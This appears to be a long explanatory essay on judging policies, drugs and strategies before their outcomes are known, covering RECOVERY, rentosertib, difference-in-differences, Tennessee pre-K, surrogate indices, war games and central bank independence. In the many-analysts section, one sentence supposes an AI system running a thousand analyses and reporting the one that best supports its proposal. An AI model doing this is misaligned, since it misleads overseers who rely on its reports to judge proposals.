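RECOVERY also depended on features of the disease that trial organisers could not reproduce. Covid-19 filled hospitals with eligible patients within weeks, and most of those who died did so soon after admission, so a 28-day follow-up captured most of the deaths. A trial of a slow-acting dementia drug could enrol patients as quickly but would need a longer follow-up. Doctors also knew dexamethasone's common side effects from decades of use, whereas a new drug has no such record.

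### Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Half of patients die within three to four years, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes the early work. AI software predicted that blocking an enzyme called TNIK would reduce scarring. The researchers then used AI to design molecules to fit the enzyme, and tested them in the laboratory and in animals. Going from the target to a candidate ready for safety studies took about 18 months. A later trial of the drug with 78 healthy volunteers raised no major safety concerns.

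*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design of the next trial, a phase 2a study of 71 patients in China. Patients were randomly assigned in equal proportions to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and they continued their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety. Patients tolerated the drug, though liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium occurred occasionally.

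The researchers also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those taking the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

That result is promising but very uncertain, because each group had only about 18 patients. The published 95% confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining them puts the difference between the groups at roughly −11 to 248 mL, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or none. The 60 mg dose also did best of the three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is. Larger doses did seem to work better, as one would expect if the drug has a real effect.

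Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China in the double-blind trial and give them either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial mainly measures how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well. That is at least twice as long as the AI-assisted work from target to candidate took. No regulator has approved the drug.

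The trial should show whether the improvement lasts for a year. It may not show whether patients live longer, since forced vital capacity is partly a surrogate for survival. Forced vital capacity matters to patients because it reflects how well their lungs work, but the drug could also affect survival in ways that the measurement misses, for instance through the liver. Xu says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so no earlier drugs of this type can show whether a gain in lung capacity leads to a longer life.

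Insilico also cites a study in which the drug lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which estimate age from measurements of the body. These clocks are even weaker surrogates, because nobody has shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their age on such a clock.

Rare harms will remain uncertain too. Even if all 320 patients took the drug and none had a particular serious side effect, its true rate could still be nearly 1%. The results will also come only from patients in China. Another trial, a phase 2a study planned for 60 patients in the United States, is too small to establish whether the drug works equally well elsewhere.

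## Economic and social policy

A drug trial can enrol thousands of patients, but the United States has only 50 states and most countries have a single central bank. Comparisons between so few units detect only large effects. Governments also tend to adopt policies for reasons connected with the outcome. Cities hire more police when crime is rising, for example, so a simple comparison can make police appear to cause crime.

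Policies also have *spillovers*, or effects on people outside the programme. If a scheme helps some job seekers find work, they may take jobs that others would have got, so the others are no longer a fair comparison group. By the time a reform shows its effect, the government may have altered it, or the economy may have changed so much that the same reform would work differently.

### Difference-in-differences

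Economists can sometimes estimate a policy's effect without an experiment by using *difference-in-differences*. They measure how an outcome changed in a place that adopted the policy, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar place that did not.

Card and Krueger (1994) used this method in *Minimum Wages and Employment*. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, while the minimum in neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. Card and Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states shortly before the rise and again late that year. The table gives the average number of workers per restaurant, counting each part-time worker as half.

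| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Subtracting Pennsylvania's change in employment from New Jersey's removes lasting differences between the states. These would distort a comparison made only after the rise, because Pennsylvania's restaurants were larger to begin with. The subtraction also removes the effect of other events in 1992 that affected both states equally, which looking at New Jersey alone would not. The result is 0.59 − (−2.16), or about 2.75 extra workers per restaurant, although standard theory predicted a loss.

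The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the policy both places would have changed by the same amount. Most of the estimated gain comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the estimate depends on whether New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost 2.16 workers each without the wage rise. Nobody can observe whether they would have. If they would have gained one worker each instead, the wage rise reduced employment by about 0.4 jobs per restaurant.

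In general, the estimate equals the true effect plus any gap between the trends the two places would have had without the policy. Surveying more restaurants doesn't shrink that gap, because a local slump could affect every restaurant in Pennsylvania at once. Economists usually check whether the two places had similar trends for several years before the policy. If they did, it is more plausible that the trends would have stayed similar without it, but a new influence could still have arrived at the same time as the policy. Economists still disagreed about New Jersey in 2000, when Neumark and Wascher used payroll records from restaurants in the two states and found that the minimum wage increase had reduced employment. Card and Krueger replied with government data that suggested no effect or a small gain.

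### One hypothesis, 73 teams

Analysts can disagree even when they have identical data. *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) measured the extent of this disagreement among 161 researchers in 73 teams. Each team used the same international surveys of attitudes to public provision, such as pensions and health care, to test whether immigration reduces public support for it.

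The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About 25% showed that immigration significantly reduced support, 17% showed that it significantly increased support, and 58% could not be distinguished from zero. Some teams reached different conclusions for different measures. Of the 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it.

Breznau and colleagues then recorded each team's choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to use, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results either.

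This was a hard case, because the surveys covered few countries and immigration changes slowly. Teams would probably agree more about a randomised trial, which leaves the analyst fewer choices. But an overseer who reads one study of survey data sees only one of many defensible answers. An AI system could run a thousand analyses in an afternoon and report the one that best supports its proposal.

### Moving to Opportunity

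Randomisation settles many of these arguments, but researchers still have to wait for the outcome. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 low-income families from high-poverty housing projects in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York in the Moving to Opportunity experiment. The department randomly offered some families a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%, offered others an ordinary voucher without that restriction, and gave a control group no voucher.

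Early evaluations found that moving improved adults' physical and mental health but had no significant effect on the earnings or employment of adults and older youths. The youngest children were still too young to work. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) linked the families to tax records up to 2012 and looked separately at children who were under 13 when their families entered the experiment.

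In their mid-twenties, children from families offered the restricted voucher had annual incomes averaging $1,624 more than the control group's. Only 48% of these families had used the voucher. If the whole gain went to children in those families, it averaged $3,477 each, or 31% of the control group's average income of $11,270. The offer also raised college attendance by 2.5 percentage points, from 16.5%. For children aged 13 to 18 at the start, the estimated effect was a $967 reduction in annual income, which could be due to chance.

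The early evaluations were right about the people they measured. Chetty and colleagues also found little effect on adults' earnings, and they found no effect on children's economic outcomes when they used only data up to 2008 and ignored age. The gain appeared when they used later data and also separated the children by age.

Chetty and Hendren had already studied more than five million families who moved, and found that children gained more from a better area if they were younger when they arrived. They therefore expected the same pattern before they returned to the voucher experiment, which makes it less likely that they found it by luck after examining many subgroups. In a test that allowed for the many subgroups, results this strong for the younger children would have occurred less than 1% of the time if the vouchers did nothing. It remains uncertain why younger children gained more.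 They may benefit from more years in a better area, or moving may disrupt their lives less.

### Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme

Tennessee offers a free year of pre-kindergarten to four-year-olds from low-income families. Its early results were good, but later ones were bad. Hopes that such programmes have lasting benefits come largely from Perry Preschool and Abecedarian, two small, intensive projects whose pupils did better as adults. Tennessee opened pilot sites in 1996 and expanded the programme statewide in 2005. A randomised study of the programme began with children who entered in 2009 and 2010.

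*Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed children through state records after they applied to 79 prekindergarten sites that had more applicants than places. A lottery gave 1,852 children an offer and put 1,138 on a waiting list. About 13% of the children with offers didn't attend, and 34% of those on the waiting list got in anyway. The researchers therefore multiplied the difference between the groups by about 1.9 to estimate the effect of attending.

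At the end of the year, attenders scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than other children on a combined achievement measure, according to Farran, Lipsey and Durkin (2021), in *Scaling up Pre-k Statewide*. A gain of that size moves a child from the middle of the group to about the 63rd percentile. The early tests covered only children whose parents had agreed to them, 1,076 in all. The advantage had disappeared by the end of kindergarten, as Brookings' *As many states look to expand pre-K programs* describes. State tests of the full sample later showed attenders behind, by these fractions of a standard deviation:

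| | Third grade | Sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.12 | −0.24 |
| Mathematics | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Science | −0.19 | −0.25 |

Only the third-grade reading gap could easily be due to chance. The sixth-grade gap in mathematics is equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 37th. By sixth grade, 23.1% of the children with offers had broken school rules, compared with 18.5% of those on the waiting list. The children with offers were also more likely to be in special education (11.7%, compared with 8.4%), though this may be partly because schools had an extra year to identify their needs.

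*A Reanalysis of the Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* criticised the 2015 report on the study for not relying on the lottery, but Durkin and colleagues say the reanalysis produced results comparable to their own through third grade. Nobody has established why the gains reversed, though Farran and Lipsey have suggested that an overly academic curriculum put children off school. Among the children whose parents were interviewed, most of those who didn't attend the program were at home with a parent or another carer.

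Some non-randomised studies of pre-kindergarten have found more favourable results. Researchers compared North Carolina counties as state spending on the programme grew, and linked higher spending to higher third-grade test scores. North Carolina's programme may have been better, but Durkin and colleagues point out that places that expand pre-kindergarten quickly may also be improving their schools in other ways. That would violate the parallel-trends assumption, which is that scores would have changed by the same amount across counties if spending had not differed.

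Inspecting the programme would not have revealed the problem either. It met nine of ten quality standards from the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER) both when it began and in 2024–25, according to NIEER's *Tennessee has Focused on Quality Improvement* (2026). Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022) reports that a 2016 law changed the programme by making sites compete for grants based on quality. The sixth-grade results therefore describe an older version.

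Pre-kindergarten may have benefits that sixth-grade tests miss. The economist Emily Oster notes that pre-kindergarten in Boston raised high school graduation and college attendance without corresponding gains in test scores. Tennessee's pupils might also do better as adults than their scores suggest. Funding for a follow-up of these pupils in high school ended in June 2025, but the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* lists no publication on how pre-kindergarten affected them in high school.

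### The surrogate index

Few governments can wait until children reach their mid-twenties before deciding on a policy. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two sets of data:

- an experiment that records who received the treatment and their early outcomes, but not the late outcome
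- records of other people that include the same early outcomes and the late one, but not who received the treatment

Both can include characteristics from before the treatment, such as age or past earnings.

The researcher uses the second dataset to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones, then applies it to everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the comparison group. With random assignment and a linear formula, this is

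τ = γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

where each Δ is the treatment's effect on one early outcome and γ is the weight of that outcome in the formula. Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3-point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

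The estimate is unbiased under three assumptions. Assignment to the treatment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for pre-treatment characteristics. The early outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's condition, which means that once they are known, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the late outcome. The early outcomes must also predict the late one in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. Adding more early outcomes makes Prentice's condition more plausible, because they can capture more of the ways the treatment works.

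Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, an experiment had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later data, fitted the formula to 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and tried to reproduce that figure.

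| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The average effect so far is a poor guide to the nine-year result because the gains faded. The index came within 0.3 points of that result after a year and a half.

A real decision would be harder. The outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, including the first six, which supply about 2 of the 6.4 points. Athey and colleagues also already knew the 36-quarter result, so they could see that six quarters were enough. An official who stopped after four quarters would have estimated 4.7 points, with a margin of error of only about one point either way.

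The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. With six quarters of data, the later employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than that of similar people at the other sites. The six-quarter data allow any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points if the researchers drop only comparability, or from −18.6 to 12.4 points if they drop only Prentice's condition instead. Most of the method's apparent precision therefore comes from its assumptions.

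*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard surrogate index substantially underestimated the effect of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Participants earned less at first because they were in training. In ordinary records, people with low early earnings often have other disadvantages that also reduce their later earnings, so the index predicted low later earnings for the trainees too. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* compares surrogate estimates with the actual results of nine randomised trials in development economics and also finds that the estimates tend to be too low.

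In Tennessee, an index based on test scores at the end of pre-kindergarten would probably have wrongly predicted that attenders would do better in sixth grade. If children who score one standard deviation higher at the end of pre-kindergarten usually score half a standard deviation higher in sixth grade, the index would have predicted a gain of 0.16 standard deviations. Among the children who took the early tests, attenders scored 0.23 standard deviations lower in sixth-grade mathematics. Early scores normally predict later ones partly because both reflect a child's home and abilities, which a year of pre-kindergarten may not change. An index based on third-grade scores would probably have correctly predicted a loss, but it would have taken four more years.

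In Moving to Opportunity, an index based on test scores would have missed the gain in adult income. Sanbonmatsu, Kling and colleagues (2006) found no significant improvement in children's reading or mathematics four to seven years after their families entered the experiment. An index that included neighbourhood poverty would probably have predicted a gain, but the prediction might have been far too large or too small, because families in richer and poorer areas also differ in many other ways.

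Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have matched the long-term results of real programmes. This could take years off the evaluation of a new job-training scheme that resembles old ones but, as with surrogates for drugs, it would help less with an unfamiliar kind of policy.

### Pilots and staggered introduction

Many policies are easier to test than people think, because governments often lack the money or staff to start a programme everywhere at once. If they choose at random which places start first, the places still waiting form a fair comparison group.

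Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor mothers if their children attended school and the family visited clinics. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 about a year and a half later. Schultz (2004) found that it raised school enrolment by about 3.5 percentage points, with the largest gain among girls who had just finished primary school.

A pilot can also measure spillovers. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly varied the share of educated young job seekers who were offered job counselling in 235 French labour markets, from none to all. Those with an offer were more likely to find stable work, but partly at the expense of those without one, so the overall benefit was very small. An ordinary trial within each town would have overstated the benefit, because its comparison group would have included the job seekers who lost out.

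Staggered introduction has limits. Once Progresa's waiting villages joined, researchers could measure only the effect of starting a year and a half earlier. And if officials choose the order instead of randomizing it, researchers have to rely on difference-in-differences, which can give wrong estimates when a policy's effect grows over time. Suppose a policy makes test scores 2 points higher than they would otherwise be in its first year and 4 points higher in its second. One region adopts it in 2024 and another in 2025. Scores rise by 2 points in both regions between those years, so comparing them suggests that the policy has no effect. Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that the standard calculation includes comparisons of this kind. Newer methods avoid them by comparing adopters only with places that have not yet adopted the policy.

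The full programme may also differ from the pilot. In Kenya, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) found that extra teachers on short contracts raised test scores when a charity ran the scheme, but not when the government did.

Economy-wide measures are the hardest to test. A central bank can't set different interest rates for randomly chosen towns. It also tends to cut rates when it expects a slump, so cuts often come before bad years even if they help. Governments can pilot other measures, but a pilot omits important effects. Finland tested a basic income by paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. The trial could show how the recipients behaved, but not what would happen to wages, prices and taxes if everyone received the money.

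Comparing regions can also exaggerate a benefit. Suppose half the regions of a country cut business taxes and gain 1% in employment by attracting firms from the other half, which loses 1%. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 2%, although the country as a whole has gained nothing. If every region then cuts its taxes, none can attract firms from the others, and no comparison region remains, so the government is close to making a one-off decision.

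## Strategy and the design of institutions

Strategy and the design of institutions such as constitutions and central banks consist largely of one-off decisions. A company can enter a market for the first time only once, and a country at war can't go back and try the other plan. Competitors and enemies also adapt. A surprise attack works partly because the enemy doesn't expect it, so its success is weak evidence about how a second one would go.

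### What one failure tells an observer

A good choice can end badly. Suppose a plan fails, and an observer had thought it equally likely that its chance of success was 70% or 50%. A plan with a 70% chance fails 30% of the time, and one with a 50% chance fails half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this plan had a 70% chance is now

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375.

The failure lowers an observer's confidence that the plan had a 70% chance of success only from 50% to 37.5%. A success would have raised it to about 58%. An observer who started out 80% sure would still be 71% sure after the failure.

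The observer would need the results of about 47 similar plans to distinguish a 70% chance of success from a 50% chance with the power and significance that Lehr's rule assumes. No company enters 47 markets under the same conditions. One result is more informative when the possible chances are further apart. If the plan's chance of success was either 70% or 5%, and the observer considered the two equally likely, a success would raise the probability that it was 70% to 93%.

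Blame is also hard to assign, because the overseer never sees how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose the overseer chose a plan with a 70% chance of success over one with a 50% chance, and their outcomes are independent. In 15% of cases the chosen plan fails and the alternative would have worked, and in another 15% both would have failed. The overseer made the right choice in both kinds of case but can't tell them apart.

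A planner with a long record is easier to judge, because about 70 of every 100 plans they give a 70% chance should succeed if their estimates are accurate. Philip Tetlock has tested political forecasters in much this way.

### AI advice to Kenyan businesses

Researchers can test business advice by giving it to many firms at once. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026), Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave 322 owners access to an adviser built on GPT-4, a model from March 2023, and gave the other 318 business-training guides. Owners with the adviser asked it questions over WhatsApp and usually got three to five suggestions in reply. The researchers surveyed owners from May to November 2023, following them for about two and a half months after the adviser became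 available.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Owners above the median may have gained more than 15%, though this is less certain, since a gap at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if the adviser had no effect on them.

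The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices or advertising more, while successful owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their own business. Examples in Otis and colleagues' 2024 version include finding another source of power during blackouts and stocking a popular car-wash detergent. This may mean that struggling owners were worse at recognising good advice, but that explanation is more tentative than the main results because it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers.

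The experiment could measure the adviser's effect because it gave hundreds of firms the same treatment, but it can't show whether any particular owner was right to cut prices. Two and a half months may be too short for advertising to pay off, and the owners reported their own figures. A newer model might give better advice.

Noise was a problem even with 640 businesses. After the adviser's introduction, monthly profits averaged about 26,000 shillings, with a standard deviation of about 31,000. By Lehr's rule, a simple comparison of one month's profits would reliably detect only differences of about 27% or more. Otis and colleagues reduced the noise by combining four surveys and adjusting for each firm's earlier performance.

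### Business plans that investors liked

Asking investors what they think of a plan is much quicker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) took ten plans from applicants to a European accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. They corrected the spelling and grammar of the original plans so that raters would not mark them down for mistakes.

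In February 2024, 250 people with investing experience rated all ten plans. For each plan they saw either the original or the AI version, without knowing which. On average, they rated the AI versions 0.14 standard deviations higher and recommended them for the accelerator five percentage points more often than the originals (57%). The advantage came from the five plans the accelerator had rejected. For the five it had accepted, the two versions did about equally well.

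The 2,500 ratings are good evidence that such investors liked the AI versions of these ten plans. Adding more raters would not show whether investors would also like AI versions of other plans, or whether the businesses would have made money. The raters tended to prefer the plans that the accelerator had accepted, but the accelerator had also judged them before any outcome was known.

Csaszar and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a startup competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average scores. On a related measure, agreement was 0.51 between the model and the judges' average, but only 0.25 between individual judges. Averaging removes noise, and the averages of two separate panels of four such judges would be expected to agree at about 0.57, so the model's higher figure doesn't mean that it was a better judge than an investor. A model that predicts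 investors' opinions well may also reproduce their mistakes.

In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that single AI rankings of business models were often inconsistent and biased, but combined rankings tended to resemble experts' rankings.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested newer models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, against a real outcome by having them predict how 30 live Kickstarter projects would rank by money raised. The researchers registered the predictions before the campaigns ended, so the results couldn't have been in the models' training data. The models predicted the ranking much better than managers and investors did. That is better evidence than ratings alone, but the outcome arrived soon after the forecast and covers only fundraising, and a project can raise a lot of money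 without ever delivering a good product.

Simulations can include longer-term consequences. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 AI models on an exercise in which players run a battery company and decide how much to invest in new technology. Players cannot reverse their decisions, and feedback is delayed. Leading models from the second half of 2025 did worse than both earlier models and business students, partly because they favoured the existing business over future growth. Researchers can run such an exercise many times, but its designers decided in advance how the market would respond.

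### What war games can test

In a war game, teams command opposing sides and take turns making decisions, while umpires or a computer model work out the results. Unlike studying a plan on paper, this tests it against an opponent who is trying to beat it. Players might discover that two commanders are counting on the same ships, or that the enemy can close a port the plan depends on.

In 2002 Paul Van Riper, a retired general, played the enemy in a large American military exercise called Millennium Challenge. He sent orders by motorcycle to avoid electronic surveillance, then sank 16 American ships in a simulated attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his side could do. One workable attack is enough to expose a weakness, so a defeat like this deserves attention. A win is weaker evidence, because a real enemy may try something that no player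 thought of.

A war game's result also depends on assumptions, such as how many missiles hit their targets. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported on 24 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The invasion failed in most of them, with heavy losses on all sides. Varying the assumptions between runs helped show which mattered most. But if all 24 runs used the same wrong assumption about how hard Taiwan's army would fight, more runs with that assumption would have the same bias.

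Even a battle that follows may not settle whether a war game was right. Japanese officers rehearsed their plan before the Battle of Midway in 1942. By the usual account, an umpire ruled that American land-based bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, and a senior officer, Matome Ugaki, partly reversed the ruling. In the battle, Japan lost four carriers to planes from American carriers, while the land-based bombers hit none. Writers often treat the umpire's ruling as a warning Ugaki should have heeded, but it was right about the danger to the carriers and wrong about which planes posed it.

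In diplomatic games, players also have to guess what foreign leaders want. In September 1964, American officials played a game called Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it stop fighting. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, with much the same result. But officials in 1964 had no way to confirm that North Vietnam's leaders would behave like the people playing them.

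### How long constitutions last

Institutions have left a long historical record. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), compiled data on constitutions around the world and reported that only half last more than nineteen years. They found that social and political crises put constitutions at risk, but that some design features, such as being easier to amend, lower the risk.

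The publisher's page for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* gives nine years instead of nineteen. Such figures depend on how researchers treat constitutions still in force. Counting only those that have ended leaves out many of the longest-lasting ones. Researchers can avoid this by estimating the risk that a constitution ends at each age, given that it has lasted that long, as I-CONnect's *Are constitutions like marriage?* describes. A constitution still in force after 30 years then counts as having survived 30 years, and researchers don't have to guess when it will end.

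Norway's constitution shows why the effect of design is hard to isolate. It has lasted more than 200 years, whereas only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached 100, according to The Local. (Many of the 900 are less than 100 years old.) Ginsburg and Melton attribute its long life to how easily Norwegians can change it. But Norway has also been fairly rich and peaceful for much of that time, and a peaceful country may find it easier both to agree on amendments and to keep its constitution. To address this sort of problem, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) extended the analysis to geography, social diversity and history in *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*. Even with such adjustments, researchers cannot account for some unmeasured differences between countries.

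A constitution's endurance also fails to measure much of what makes it good. The Soviet constitution of 1936 lasted 41 years, but the government did not allow the freedom of speech it promised. An overseer who chose a constitution for its expected lifespan might choose one that a dictator could easily ignore.

### The evidence on central bank independence

An independent central bank sets interest rates without taking orders from politicians. The argument for independence is that a government facing an election is tempted to cut rates to boost the economy, even if it has promised low inflation. Workers and businesses expect this, so they raise wages and prices in advance. The country then gets higher inflation without a lasting gain in output.

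In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Adam Posen objected that countries where banks and the public dislike inflation may both make the central bank independent and keep inflation low. The sample is also very small. Even if eight of the countries, chosen at random, had made their central banks independent, Lehr's rule suggests that researchers could reliably detect only a difference in inflation of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

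Nagel (2026) reviews the later research in *Central bank independence* and concludes that independence lowers inflation. The effect is often smaller once researchers allow for confounding, and it varies between countries. Nagel is president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, so he has an interest in that conclusion, though he also cites critics.

Laws are an imperfect measure of central bank independence, because a government can put pressure on a legally independent bank. Early studies of developing countries found no link between legal independence and inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. It is unclear which causes which, since governments may dismiss governors because inflation is high.

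Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024 and used news reports to judge which had political motives. With a form of difference-in-differences, they found that interest rates fell and inflation rose after the announcement of a politically motivated change.

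Economic growth also rose at first, so an overseer who looked only at early growth could mistake political interference for a success. Where the new governor had unorthodox views, long-term inflation expectations rose one percentage point more over two years than in the comparison group, which suggests that people had come to trust the central bank less.

Difference-in-differences avoids Posen's objection where the public's dislike of inflation is long-standing, but governments may also replace governors when they expect trouble. Bolhuis and colleagues adjust for earlier economic trends, but can't adjust for everything a government knew. Most of the advanced economies had none of the political changes, which were concentrated in a handful of countries. The results are reasonable evidence that interference raises inflation in countries like those, but weaker evidence about what would happen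 if another country made its central bank independent by law.

The benefits of a law that makes a central bank more independent may also arrive slowly. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (*Long run inflation*, 2025) found that greater independence affects inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. *Why central bank independence matters*, a European Central Bank blog post, measures a bank's credibility by how close inflation stays to its target. The average reform between 1990 and 2020 raised credibility, measured this way, by 6% after ten years, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026).

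### Institutions and rare crises

An institution also has to work in a crisis, so years of normal operation may reveal little about its quality. Helge Berger of the International Monetary Fund says in Reuters' *Inflation fight again putting central bank independence under strain, policymakers say* that central bank independence is easy when inflation is low and much harder when the bank has to do unpopular things.

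Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis has a 5% chance of starting in any year, and that a good design survives 90% of crises while a bad one survives 50%. There is about a 60% chance that ten years pass without a crisis, leaving the overseer no wiser about which design they have. If one crisis comes and the institution survives, the probability that its design is good rises only from 50% to 64%.

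A fault in an institution's rules can stay hidden for more than a century. The American Electoral Count Act of 1887 set out how Congress counts the votes for president. Its wording was vague, but this caused little trouble until the dispute over the 2020 election, and Congress rewrote the law in 2022. An overseer who can't wait for a crisis has to rely on earlier evidence, such as rehearsals, forecasts or prediction markets.

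### Checking a strategy part by part

Some strategists would object that few large strategies are really one-off. A plan to expand abroad contains hundreds of smaller claims about rents, wages, delivery times and customers, and the company can check many of them within weeks. It can also open one shop before opening fifty. An overseer could ask an AI system to break its plan into such claims, and reject the plan if an important one proves false.

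The objection has some force, but someone still has to decide how the parts fit together. A firm may know that AI speeds up a task without knowing which tasks are worth speeding up. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 startups on where AI creates value within a firm. Startups that learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it, so they had apparently been missing many.

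The Kenyan experiment is a good test of the objection because much of the advice was to make small changes that an owner could try and then reverse. Suppose a shop's weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20% of their average. By Lehr's rule, the owner could reliably detect a 30% fall by comparing about seven weeks before a change with seven weeks after it. To detect a 10% fall, roughly the size of the loss among struggling owners, they would need 64 weeks before and 64 after.

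An owner could therefore catch a disastrous price cut fairly quickly, but would probably miss one that did only as much harm as the advice seems to have done on average. Otis and colleagues could detect that harm within months because they compared hundreds of businesses. An owner who changed prices, advertising and stock in the same month would find it even harder to tell which change caused the harm. A price cut that does well in a test can still be a bad strategy if competitors then cut their prices too.

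## How well people judge options before the outcome is known

A government planning a school reform, or a company planning to enter a new market, has to decide long before it knows the outcome. It can gather evidence, but someone still has to judge how the option will turn out. Some experts do this very well, while others do little better than chance and feel just as confident.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

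*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's field must contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions although they had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein admired the fire commanders he studied, who made good decisions under severe time pressure.

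Both conditions follow from the idea that intuition is a form of recognition. An expert notices something that matches earlier cases, often without knowing what. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell that some babies were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and worked out which signs they used. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had seen many sick babies, and later tests and symptoms showed them whether they were right.

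A stock trader gets plenty of practice and prompt feedback, but has no reliable cues to learn. If public information showed which shares were about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. But cues don't have to be perfect. A good poker player loses many hands but can still learn which bets make money over time.

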